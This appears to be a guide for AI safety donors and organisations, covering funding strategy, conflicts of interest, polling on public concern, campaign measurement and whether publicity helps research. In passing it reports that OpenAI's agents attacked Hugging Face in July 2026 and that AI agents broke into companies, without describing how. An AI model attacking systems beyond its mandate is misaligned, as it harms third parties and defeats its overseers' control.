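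Funders can also withdraw without announcing it. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the money seemed not to have materialised and that the pledge had been removed from the fund's website. A tapering gift works best if the recipient uses the time to find new supporters. If the $5 million organisation raised an extra $1 million each year after the first, its annual budgets would be $12 million, $11 million, $10 million and $8 million, so it would never have to cut more than $2 million at once.

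### Own staff or outside evaluators

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz hired no staff for their foundation, Good Ventures. They worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a research project that became Coefficient Giving. It is now open to other donors too, and directed over $200 million from them in 2025. Tuna thinks many wealthy people would rather join something like this than start their own foundation.

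Coefficient Giving is looking for donors who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview offers advice to people giving at least $1 million a year and accepts gifts of more than $100,000 to its private funds.

Outside evaluators are usually cheaper than hiring staff for a medium-sized donor. At Lightcone Commons' standard 5% fee, someone giving $5 million a year would pay $250,000, about what one experienced grantmaker might cost in salary and overheads. Someone giving $50 million would pay $2.5 million at that rate and could hire a small team instead, though large donors can get a lower fee.

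The argument for hiring a grantmaking team is that the field already depends heavily on Coefficient Giving's judgment. A donor who follows its advice adds money but no independent judgment. A new team helps more if it examines work that other funders can't support or don't understand. But if it recruits its grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, the field may not gain any more grantmakers or become less dependent on one funder's views.

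A donor could start by paying an outside adviser to help with most decisions and a part-time evaluator with different contacts to look for good grants the adviser misses. After a year, the donor will know whether the evaluator found any.

### Existing organisations or new ones

Existing organisations have a track record that a donor can check, and some can grow quickly. Smith reports that Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's latest recommendation for Redwood is about twice that amount. Epoch AI's renewal is more than double the support it received over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

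Before paying for growth like that, a donor should ask what could prevent it. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, asked this about its own growth before any AI fortune arrived. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, it found that many more recipients would need phones and secured money to build up a supply. A safety research group might similarly hire two research managers a year before it needs them.

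New organisations can try ideas that existing ones have no time for, but they need founders, and many will fail. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers funding in stages, with $200,000 to $2 million at the start and up to $200 million or more for an organisation ready to expand. A donor with $15 million could do something similar by giving six teams $500,000 each and then giving the best two $6 million each, so that $12 million goes to teams that have already worked together for a year. The donor needs someone who can tell which two are best, though, and a year may be too short for research.

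The money an organisation raises later is an unreliable test of how much it does for safety. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organisations in AI safety and security, reports 30 launches and $500 million in follow-on funding. Other funders and investors evidently liked these organisations, but a company can raise a lot of money because it has a good product, even if it does little for safety.

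### Conflicts of interest

Much AI safety work involves judging AI companies. An evaluator tests a model before release, or a policy group argues for rules that could cost a developer billions. If their salaries come from that developer's shares, a harsh finding can reduce their future income.

Giving away shares won't end the Anthropic founders' control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, owned through a company the founders control, that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. World Journal explains that a founder who gave away 98% of their ordinary shares could still take part in that vote. A nonprofit supported by the founders would therefore depend on people who still run a company it may need to criticise.

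The conflict of interest can also involve a competitor. When OpenAI wanted an independent investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the groups it brought in included Redwood, which is largely funded by Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. KSL reports that he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares to an undisclosed nonprofit the year before so that they wouldn't profit personally. There is no evidence that the shares influenced Redwood's work, but readers can't fully check the arrangement without knowing which nonprofit holds them.

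Funders have adopted several rules:

- Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which doesn't work on AI policy.
- Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy.
- The OpenAI Foundation lets its community grantees use any company's AI tools or none, and its cities programme doesn't require OpenAI's products either.

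The first rule removes most of the financial motive. A little may remain, because Coefficient Giving could give the malaria charity less of its own money if the donated shares do well. Astralis's rule is stricter and easier to explain, but if every funder followed it, the field would turn away most of the new money. The OpenAI Foundation's rule protects a grantee's choice of software. That is useful to a local newspaper, but the rule doesn't cover a researcher who publishes a damaging report about OpenAI.

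Recipients can add protections too. An evaluator that accepts Anthropic shares should sell them as soon as it is allowed to, because if it keeps $10 million worth and its report lowers the price by 10%, it loses $1 million. The grant agreement should say that the donor can't delay or edit publications. The donor can also help by making the gift final, letting an independent board divide it, and giving up any power to direct later payments. The evaluator can also limit how much of its budget comes from people with shares in any one company it tests.

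Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The campaign may be right on every point, but Anthropic and its competitors will have to follow any laws that result. A policy group with such a donor should disclose the gift whenever it supports a rule that affects the donor.

### Warning signs

A donor should slow down or ask questions if:

- the recipient is hiring against pledges from people whose shares are still locked up
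- its budget has doubled but it has no more experienced managers than before
- other donations fall in the first year and nobody is trying to replace them
- its plan for the year after the gift is to ask the same donor again
- the adviser who recommended the gift has close ties to the recipient and hasn't mentioned them

A recipient has reason to worry if:

- the donor talks about a total but won't say how much is already in cash or when the rest can be sold
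- supporters who seem independent all hold shares in the same company, so that halving its price would leave the next payroll uncovered
- the donor wants most of the money spent before there is anyone to supervise the new staff
- staff begin to avoid topics that might upset the donor, even though nobody has asked them to

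## Measuring public attention and testing messages

Donors who fund a campaign, a documentary or a YouTube channel are paying for public attention, which is harder to measure than dollars or staff. "Attention" can mean how much the media publish about AI, how often people look it up, how worried they say they are, or how much it affects their votes. These can change independently, so campaigners should decide which one they want to change before spending money.

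### News, searches, concern and salience

News volume is a count of articles or broadcast minutes. It is most useful as a share of the same outlets' total output, and the search terms should be narrow. A count of every article that mentioned AI in November 2026 would include coverage of Anthropic's stock market listing, most of which had little to do with safety.

Google Trends measures searches for a term as a share of all searches in a place. It sets the highest share in the chosen period to 100 and scales the rest to match. If a term peaked in May and then became five times as popular in July, the May reading would be 100 on a chart that ends in June but 20 on one that includes July. Someone who compares charts downloaded at different times can therefore mistake this rescaling for a fall in interest.

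Pollsters measure the other two, concern and salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, and salience is how high the issue ranks among the things they act or vote on.

Public concern about AI was rising well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March poll in which the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was 11 points higher than in the previous April. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Most of the rise among people over 30 came in the first two years, but concern among younger adults is still growing.

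Polls reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* also found that majorities were worried about AI in October. The best recent evidence on how AI ranks among people's concerns comes from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and Gallup's monthly series *Most Important Problem*. The table gives only Gallup's question word for word.

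| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, mid-March | 1,397 US adults, by phone | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% both equally |
| AP-NORC, October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |
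| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad |
| Pew Research Center, October | US registered voters | How important is AI to your vote in the midterms? | 44% very important |
| Gallup, August and September | US adults | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | 1% named computers or technology |

The last two rows differ so much mainly because of how the pollsters asked. Pew asked about 16 issues one at a time, and voters could call all of them very important. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. AI came 11th, just behind abortion and gun policy. Gallup offers no list, and most people name only one or two problems. An organiser who wants to know whether voters will listen to an argument about AI can use Pew's figure, but Gallup's is more useful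 to a candidate who hopes AI will decide many votes.

### Why worried people vote on other things

A voter who is very worried about AI will still choose between candidates on other issues if both seem equally likely to do nothing about it. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

Many people also see AI as more of a problem for the country than for themselves. In the Ipsos poll, 57% said it was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Higher prices, by contrast, affect nearly everyone each week, and 84% of voters told Pew Research Center that the economy was very important to their vote.

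A third of Americans in the Ipsos poll said there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction. If they all meant this literally, we would expect far more than 1% to name it as the country's most important problem. Choosing "high risk" from a list takes no effort, so a campaigner shouldn't read the 33% as a third of the country living in fear of extinction.

Data centres get a stronger reaction from voters. They are local and visible, and candidates disagree about them. Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8% like such leaders. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters in November, though not the most important one. But opponents in the Quinnipiac poll gave much the same reasons as the midterm campaigns, such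 as noise and electricity costs, so a safety group can't count on all these voters to back a law on testing models.

People who are worried don't all want the same policy, either. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. But most also thought the US had to develop it faster than China, so both supporters and opponents of a slowdown can cite the poll.

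### What tends to happen after a peak

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and many people feel sure it can be solved quickly. In the third stage they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then fades as people become discouraged or bored and another problem draws their attention. In the last stage the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created at the peak often survive.

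Downs expected this cycle for problems with three features. Most people don't suffer much from them day to day, they come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and they aren't exciting enough to hold the media's interest. AI fits the first two fairly well, but the third is doubtful, because AI agents breaking into companies make good stories and AI companies disclosed several such incidents in 2026. Downs thought interest in the environment would fade more slowly than usual, since pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone.

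A campaigner should therefore expect news coverage and searches to fall from their 2026 peak, but Downs's theory doesn't predict when. One quiet month is poor evidence that the decline has begun. Comparing the quiet periods between peaks is more informative. If AI safety's share of the news in quiet months keeps rising, the issue is gaining lasting attention even though each burst of interest fades. Concern can also outlast coverage. Among Americans over 30, concern stayed high after rising rapidly from 2021 to 2023.

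### Do stories of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that stories about AI killing everyone distract people from the harm it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

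Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk.

The researchers' main result is that they found no distraction, but they could have missed a very small effect. If each group in an experiment had about 1,000 people answering a yes-or-no question, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 4.4 percentage points. Combining three such experiments would reduce it to about 2.5 points. So the study is good evidence against a large distraction effect.

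*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the claim about distraction isn't true. That goes too far, because reading a few headlines is different from following the news for a year. Newspapers also have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited hours, so stories about extinction could take space or time from other harms without making any reader care less about them. Emma Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

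### Testing a message

Campaigners also test their own messages, often with weaker designs. Two described their results in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen (2025), *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. One was the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risk. The group surveyed people who had been shown its articles and videos, and found that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk and didn't change back.

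The group estimated that its work had convinced about 1.8 million people. At a rate of 22%, that implies an audience of about 8.2 million. But people in a survey have been asked to read the article, while many people who buy the newspaper never read that article. If only one buyer in ten read it, the estimate would fall to 180,000. The founder accepted that the audience figures, mostly based on circulation, might be too high.

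The other commenter runs workshops that use interactive video. About 10% of participants thought the AI revolution was as important as the evolution of humans at the start, and about 40% did by the end. That is a large change, but the organiser asked the question right after presenting the material, when participants knew what answer the workshop supported. There was no comparison group, and a follow-up a month later might have shown that much of the change had disappeared.

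A better test assigns people at random to the message or to an unrelated one of the same length, and asks both groups the same questions several weeks later. It should also record whether people do something that takes some effort, such as writing to a representative, because people can report concern without acting on it.

The test also needs enough people. Suppose 44% of voters call AI very important and a message raises this to 47%. A campaign needs about 4,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. For a ten-point change, it would need about 390 in each group. A campaign that compares five slogans with 200 people each will probably choose its winner by chance.

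### What a dollar of video buys

Marcus Abramovitch, who also questioned the shortage of grantmakers, and Austin Chen wanted donors to be able to compare AI safety projects in the way that health charities compare treatments. They started with YouTube because its audience figures are easy to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

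The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching, and the other three are weights:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and higher for someone with more influence, money or ability to help.
- **Fidelity** measures how well a video gets an important point across. The standard is an average minute by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years. If a donor would give up five minutes of another video for one of his, its fidelity is 0.2.
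- **Message** runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video matches what the donor wants people to hear.

Costs include the value of unpaid work, minus advertising income. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote existing videos would buy only about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advert also buys about eight minutes per dollar, or 24 if its mostly American audience gets a weight of 3.

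Comparing that advert with Miles's channel and the TikTok account of Michaël Trazzi, who mostly posts clips from interviews, shows how much the weights matter. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles had produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million. Trazzi later reported 4.15 million minutes for his account, which Abramovitch thought had cost $26,000. Miles's combined weight was 12, all of it from his audience, and Trazzi's was 0.1.

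| | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted, original weights | Adjusted, TikTok fidelity raised from 0.1 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | 31.6 | 379 | 379 |
| Super Bowl advert | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Trazzi's TikTok | 160 | 16 | 72 |

Before any adjustment, Trazzi's account is five times as cost-effective as Miles's channel. With the original weights, it ranks last, behind a Super Bowl advert. Changing only the account's fidelity weight to 0.45, the value Trazzi proposed, makes it three times as cost-effective as the advert. The advert's estimate includes no fidelity weight or production costs, so the comparison favours the advert.

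If we accept all three of Trazzi's weights, his account reaches about 160, and Miles stays ahead only if Miles's audience weight is above 5. Abramovitch and Chen gave Rational Animations, another well-known channel, an audience weight of 4, so a donor who valued Miles's audience equally to that of Rational Animations would rank Trazzi first.

Miles's audience weight came partly from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But most respondents were at gatherings in San Francisco where interest in AI safety was already common. The survey is evidence that Miles reached some people who later joined the field, but it can't show how many of his other viewers did nothing.

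### Objections to the estimate

Errors in the data mattered as much as the weights. Trazzi said the original estimate of his TikTok minutes was too low by a factor of about ten. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for its whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast itself had only about one million. Miles reported 46.4 million minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97.3 million from his appearances on Computerphile, a computing channel. He thought his total funding had been about $300,000. Those figures give about 479 unadjusted minutes per dollar, 15 times the original estimate. Part of the gap exists because Abramovitch deliberately counted unpaid time as a cost.

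Another reader, Michael Dickens, doubted that the hundredth minute someone watches is worth as much as the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, and Miles had 7. Abramovitch replied that few people act because of a one-minute video, and that a minute-based measure is close enough.

Advertising prices support a position between the two. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, earned about $4 per thousand views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one, so four times the length earned only 1.75 times as much per view. Spartz also said that views of short clips sell for a tenth to a hundredth as much as views of long videos. Advertisers want customers, so their prices are only a rough guide to who might help with AI safety.

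A more basic objection is that minutes aren't the goal. Trazzi gave the example of Siliconversations, a small channel whose video about emailing representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. He said a collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations led to far fewer. For a donor who wants emails, the smaller channel was the better choice, though a ranking by minutes would probably favour the larger one. The donor would still need to find out whether the emails changed anything.

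The estimate also gives averages for existing channels, so a donor can't assume that the next dollar will do as well. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed a three-month programme for 20 new creators and supported it with the claim that each dollar yields about 120 viewer-minutes. But the ranked channels had already found an audience. If half the fellows spend their share of the money and nobody watches, the others must average 240 viewer-minutes per dollar for the programme to reach 120.

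Minutes per dollar is a sensible first check for a donor choosing between two similar channels. Comparing a podcast with a TikTok account depends so heavily on the weights that the donor might as well decide directly which audience to reach.

### Separating a campaign from the news

Organisations often credit their campaigns with attention that events caused. If an organisation had begun advertising in early July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face would have increased searches and visits to its website later that month, even if nobody had noticed its adverts.

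A comparison group helps to separate the two. Suppose the organisation spends $600,000 on adverts in cities with a million adults in total, and surveys them before and after. It also surveys similar cities where it didn't advertise. These figures are invented:

| Adults who call AI very important | June | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with adverts | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Cities without adverts | 31% | 40% | +9 points |

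The adverts raised concern by at most three points, which means they persuaded no more than 30,000 people, at a cost of at least $20 each. Concern also rose by nine points in the other cities, because people there heard about the attack too. Using only the first row would ignore that rise and overstate the campaign's effect as 120,000 people persuaded at $5 each.

Even the three-point effect may be due to chance. If each percentage comes from a survey of 1,000 people, the effect's margin of error is about six points. To reduce that to two points, the organisation would need to survey almost 9,000 people each time, which could cost more than the adverts. It should also choose the cities at random, since otherwise it may pick places where interest was already growing.

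A national campaign has no untouched cities to compare with, but it can use an interrupted time series, which involves collecting many readings before the launch, working out the trend, and checking whether later readings depart from it. In the Quinnipiac polls, concern rose by 11 points in 11 months. If that was a steady increase of one point a month, a three-point rise in the three months after a campaign would match the trend and show no effect. Two readings can't show whether the rise was steady, so the campaign would need monthly or weekly data.

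Polls can show a change over time only if they all ask the same question. Pew's 52% in June and Ipsos's 57% in October don't establish a five-point rise after the attack, because Pew asked about feelings and Ipsos asked about effects on society.

Gallup's monthly question meets that requirement. The share naming computers or technology was below 1% from May to July and 1% in August and September, a change that could be due to rounding. Gallup (2026) conducted the July survey from the 1st to the 19th, so some people answered before the attack and some after. An analyst should leave that month out. If the attack hardly affected this measure, a campaign that claims to have made AI a leading national issue over the same summer needs very good evidence.

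An interrupted time series can't separate the effect of a campaign's launch from that of another event in the same week. The campaign can reduce this problem by also tracking something that the event would affect but the campaign's adverts wouldn't, such as searches for AI in a similar country where it isn't active. A YouTube channel can compare its views with those of other AI channels in the same weeks. If views doubled on all of them after the event, the channel's latest video probably wasn't the reason.

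## Judging whether publicity helps research

A message that raises concern about AI may do nothing for research, or may set it back. Publicity can bring researchers and donors into the field and make AI safety a respectable subject. But it can also annoy scientists whose help the field needs, encourage talented people to build more powerful AI, take up senior researchers' time, and attract more newcomers than anyone can supervise. Some of these harms depend on the amount of coverage, and others on its content.

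### The coverage of 2014 and 2015

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than they are, and that it could wipe them out. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

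These warnings reached millions of people when only a few dozen were doing the research, and some AI scientists scorned them. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, said in 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more careful to involve such scientists at its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. It invited people who were building AI, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. There were no reporters, and nobody could share another participant's remarks without permission (FLI, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The conference produced a set of research priorities, and the open letter followed (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists 15 outlets that covered the letter, from the BBC to Industry Week.

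Reporters had a statement signed by leading scientists to write about, and readers who wanted to help could look up a list of research problems. The signatures also helped bring in Musk's donation. This is the best early example of publicity helping research, but much of the benefit may have come from the private meeting. FLI could have shown Musk the signatures without any newspaper coverage.

### When established scientists object

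Advocates of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics also became famous early, but neither field has attracted much money or scientific interest. Eric Drexler began promoting tiny machines that would build things atom by atom in the mid-1980s. Cryonics companies have frozen people since the 1960s in the hope that future doctors can revive them, but had preserved only about 250 by 2015.

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, compared molecular nanotechnology and cryonics for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for AI safety. In both fields, advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the chemists and cryobiologists working on the most closely related problems. Those scientists resented seeing ideas with so little evidence get more attention than their own work, and some wrongly assumed that the attention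 had brought in a lot of money.

In cryonics and nanotechnology, established scientists and funders responded by keeping the advocates out. According to one cryonicist's history, which may be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed their professional societies' rules to block new members from cryonics, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. In nanotechnology, the US government funded more feasible chemistry and materials science and largely excluded Drexler.

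This kind of exclusion hurts a young field because scientists in neighbouring fields are its most natural recruits. But Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the exclusion had made much difference. Both fields may have stayed small simply because most scientists doubted the ideas would work.

His other cases suggest that a field can survive early fame and professional hostility. In 1945 *Reader's Digest* published an abridged version of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* that reached a huge audience, and free-market economics later became dominant in the US and Britain. But Hayek was already an established economist, and he persuaded donors to support academics for decades. In bioethics, many doctors resented the philosophers and theologians who advised on medical ethics. The field still became part of medical training, helped by $10 million to $20 million from its early funders. Bioethicists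 had spent years on the subject by the time courts and government commissions needed experts.

AI safety in 2014 resembled nanotechnology in having a popular book and very little technical work. FLI's decision to work with AI scientists may be one reason AI safety avoided the reception nanotechnology got. If so, the danger comes more from exaggerated claims and contempt for other researchers than from the amount of coverage. Now that the leading companies employ safety researchers, AI scientists could hardly exclude them. The risk is greater in subjects where AI safety is only starting to recruit, such as mathematics, because a mathematician may know the field only from one widely shared interview.

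### Did the publicity help to create OpenAI?

Worry about AI can also lead people to build it. *Superintelligence* and the warnings that followed may have contributed to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015, within a year of Musk's donation for safety research.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" stop itself from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* reproduces both messages.

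*OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* records Altman telling Musk that Musk's public support would probably help the laboratory recruit, even if he had no time to spend on the project. Altman also wanted to delay releasing a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way.

ABC News reports that both men say they wanted OpenAI to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit. In April 2026 Musk told a jury that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over AI, according to Fortune (2026). But Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its original mission, so he had a reason to emphasise that the mission had been sincere. He testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company was for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts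 himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

The 2015 emails are better evidence than the testimony because they weren't written for a jury. But Altman was writing to someone who had been publicly warning about AI for months, and he may have stressed safety because he knew it would appeal to the recipient.

Rivalry with Google was another motive. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 2016 he complained that DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. This rivalry is hard to separate from fear of AI, because someone who expected AI to be just another useful product would have worried much less about Google building it first.

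Publicity's contribution is harder to judge, because accounts differ on when Musk quarrelled with Page. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, which would mean Musk was alarmed before the 2014 coverage began. The New York Times places it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the laboratory, in which case the quarrel can't have been the source of the idea.

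Bostrom's book is a more likely influence than newspaper headlines, since Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, three months before he wrote to Musk. Public arguments about AI risk therefore probably contributed to OpenAI's founding, but they may not have been necessary. One commenter on the emails argues that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so Musk would have found some other reason to distrust his competitors.

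Less coverage would not have prevented this, because the arguments only had to reach two ambitious men with access to money. The content of the coverage may matter more than the amount. If readers learn mainly that someone will soon build an extremely powerful machine, and that everything depends on who builds it first, some will want to be that person. An interview about an unsolved safety problem gives an ambitious reader something else to work on.

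### Recruits who end up building more capable AI

Publicity could do similar harm on a smaller scale if people enter the field because of safety and then take jobs making AI more capable. Ryan Kidd of MATS responded to this concern in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (May 2023), soon after the public letter calling for a pause in AI development. He argued that most MATS fellows would have gone into AI anyway. He also thought that adding one typical fellow to safety work was worth adding five to ten typical researchers to capabilities work.

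About a year later, MATS replied to critics in the comments on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that only 3.7% of surveyed alumni worked on capabilities. At the lower of Kidd's two ratios, four such people per hundred alumni would cancel out the work of less than one safety researcher. If the true share were five times as high, they would cancel out the work of only about four safety researchers.

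The ratio is Kidd's own estimate, and alumni who work on capabilities may be less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme. The calculation also covers only typical researchers. One person who founds a successful AI company could speed up AI more than hundreds of ordinary employees, so a low average doesn't rule out another OpenAI.

### Applications after ChatGPT and the 2023 letters

MATS's application figures are a way to check whether publicity brings in newcomers. The cohort that MATS's *Summer 2022* describes had 31 fellows and began before ChatGPT. Since MATS gives an acceptance rate of 33% for that summer, it must have had roughly 95 applicants. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, give the 2023 figure, and the later ones come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

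| Programme | Applications | Compared with the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | About 95 | |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 4.9 times |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 2.6 times |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 1.2 times |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 1.5 times |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 1.5 times |

The biggest relative increase in applications came in the year of ChatGPT and the pause letter. SERI MATS, as the programme was then called, closed its 2023 applications on 7 May, a few weeks before hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement could therefore only have affected later rounds.

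MATS was also growing and becoming better known over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from news coverage. In spring 2023 it advertised on Twitter and through Robert Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, but at the time it had not seen a massive influx of applicants from those sources. Most people still heard about MATS through AI safety and effective altruism groups. News coverage may have brought people into those groups first, but to find out, MATS would need to ask applicants how they first heard about AI safety.

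The events of July 2026 can't explain that summer's record number of applicants, because MATS closed applications on 18 January. A change in the application process may partly explain it. In 2023 mentors set difficult questions that discouraged some people from applying, while in 2026 applicants began with a general form about their background and motivation. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, the total also includes 569 people who had applied to an earlier round, about 26% of applicants.

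To measure the effect of a news event, MATS could publish weekly counts of first-time applicants from a round that was open when the event happened. It would have to allow for the usual rush before the deadline.

### Are there too many newcomers?

More applicants help research only if programmes can pick better people or take more of them. MATS hasn't clearly become better at picking people. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* The average was lowest in summer 2025, which had the most applicants of the four rounds. Mentors may grade each group against their own expectations, which would hide an improvement. But if a programme can't tell which applicants will do well, another thousand applicants won't help much. MATS (2026) found that information from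 applications explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings.

These ratings are also evidence against the fear that fame would fill the programme with weaker researchers. The number of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from about 240 in summer 2024 to 360 in winter 2025–26, growing much faster than applications overall. The education figures for summer 2026 are incomplete, so it isn't clear whether this continued.

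MATS has also made room for more people. Mentors became less scarce relative to applicants, with about 31 applicants per mentor in summer 2023 and 22 in summer 2026. But each mentor took about four fellows in 2023 and just over one in 2026, so the acceptance rate was much lower. A programme with many mentors may still have few places if each mentor can spare only a few hours.

Kidd replied in 2023 that some alumni start organisations that hire others. This takes time, and the field still lacks people whom employers trust to manage junior staff. Meanwhile, if 1,000 extra applicants each spend ten hours on a form and none gets in, they lose 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work.

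This harm depends on how much coverage there is and who it reaches. A television appearance that prompts thousands of students to apply will mostly lengthen the queue, while an article in a professional magazine that attracts two experienced research managers could shorten it.

### What an interview costs

Interviews and hearings take up the time of people who are already short of it. The senior researcher in the earlier example supervises four newcomers and has ten hours a week left for research. Suppose an interview takes three hours, including preparation and checking quotes, and a legislative hearing takes 40. One interview a week would use 30% of that research time, and one hearing would use four weeks of it.

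Newcomers may also lose time. Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors could often spare only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of fellows' research.

Giving 50 interviews a year would take a researcher 150 hours, compared with 250 hours to supervise one newcomer for 50 weeks. The interviews could easily be worth the time if they attract one person who can supervise others. But if they attract only people who need supervision, they make the shortage worse, both by adding to the demand for supervision and by taking up hours the researcher could have spent on it.

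This is the harm that depends most directly on the amount of publicity, but a research group can reduce it without turning every journalist away. A communications specialist can answer general questions and leave technical ones to the researcher. The group can also write an explanation of its work before the next big news event, when several reporters may call on the same day. When legislators invite a researcher to a hearing, the group should ask whether they need that researcher or would learn as much from a colleague who works on policy.

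### Questions to ask before accepting a media request

1. Will the story appear anyway? If so, what would the researcher correct or add?
2. Who will see it, and what could those people do? A story for machine-learning engineers can bring in recruits, while a general audience may include very few people who could do the research.
3. Is there a published result, or at least a well-understood problem, to talk about? If the interview is mostly about distant possibilities, can the researcher explain which claims have evidence behind them?
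4. Would a sceptical scientist in the neighbouring field find the claims fair, even without agreeing with them?
5. Could an ambitious listener conclude that the best response is to build a more powerful system first?
6. Where will the story send people who want to help, and does anyone there have time to answer them?
7. How many hours will it take, including preparation and follow-up, and which work will the researcher put off? Could someone else do it just as well?
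8. Can the researcher see the quotes before publication? If the interview is live or the journalist won't share them, which short answers would still be accurate if an editor cut everything around them?

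## Judging whether publicity helps policy

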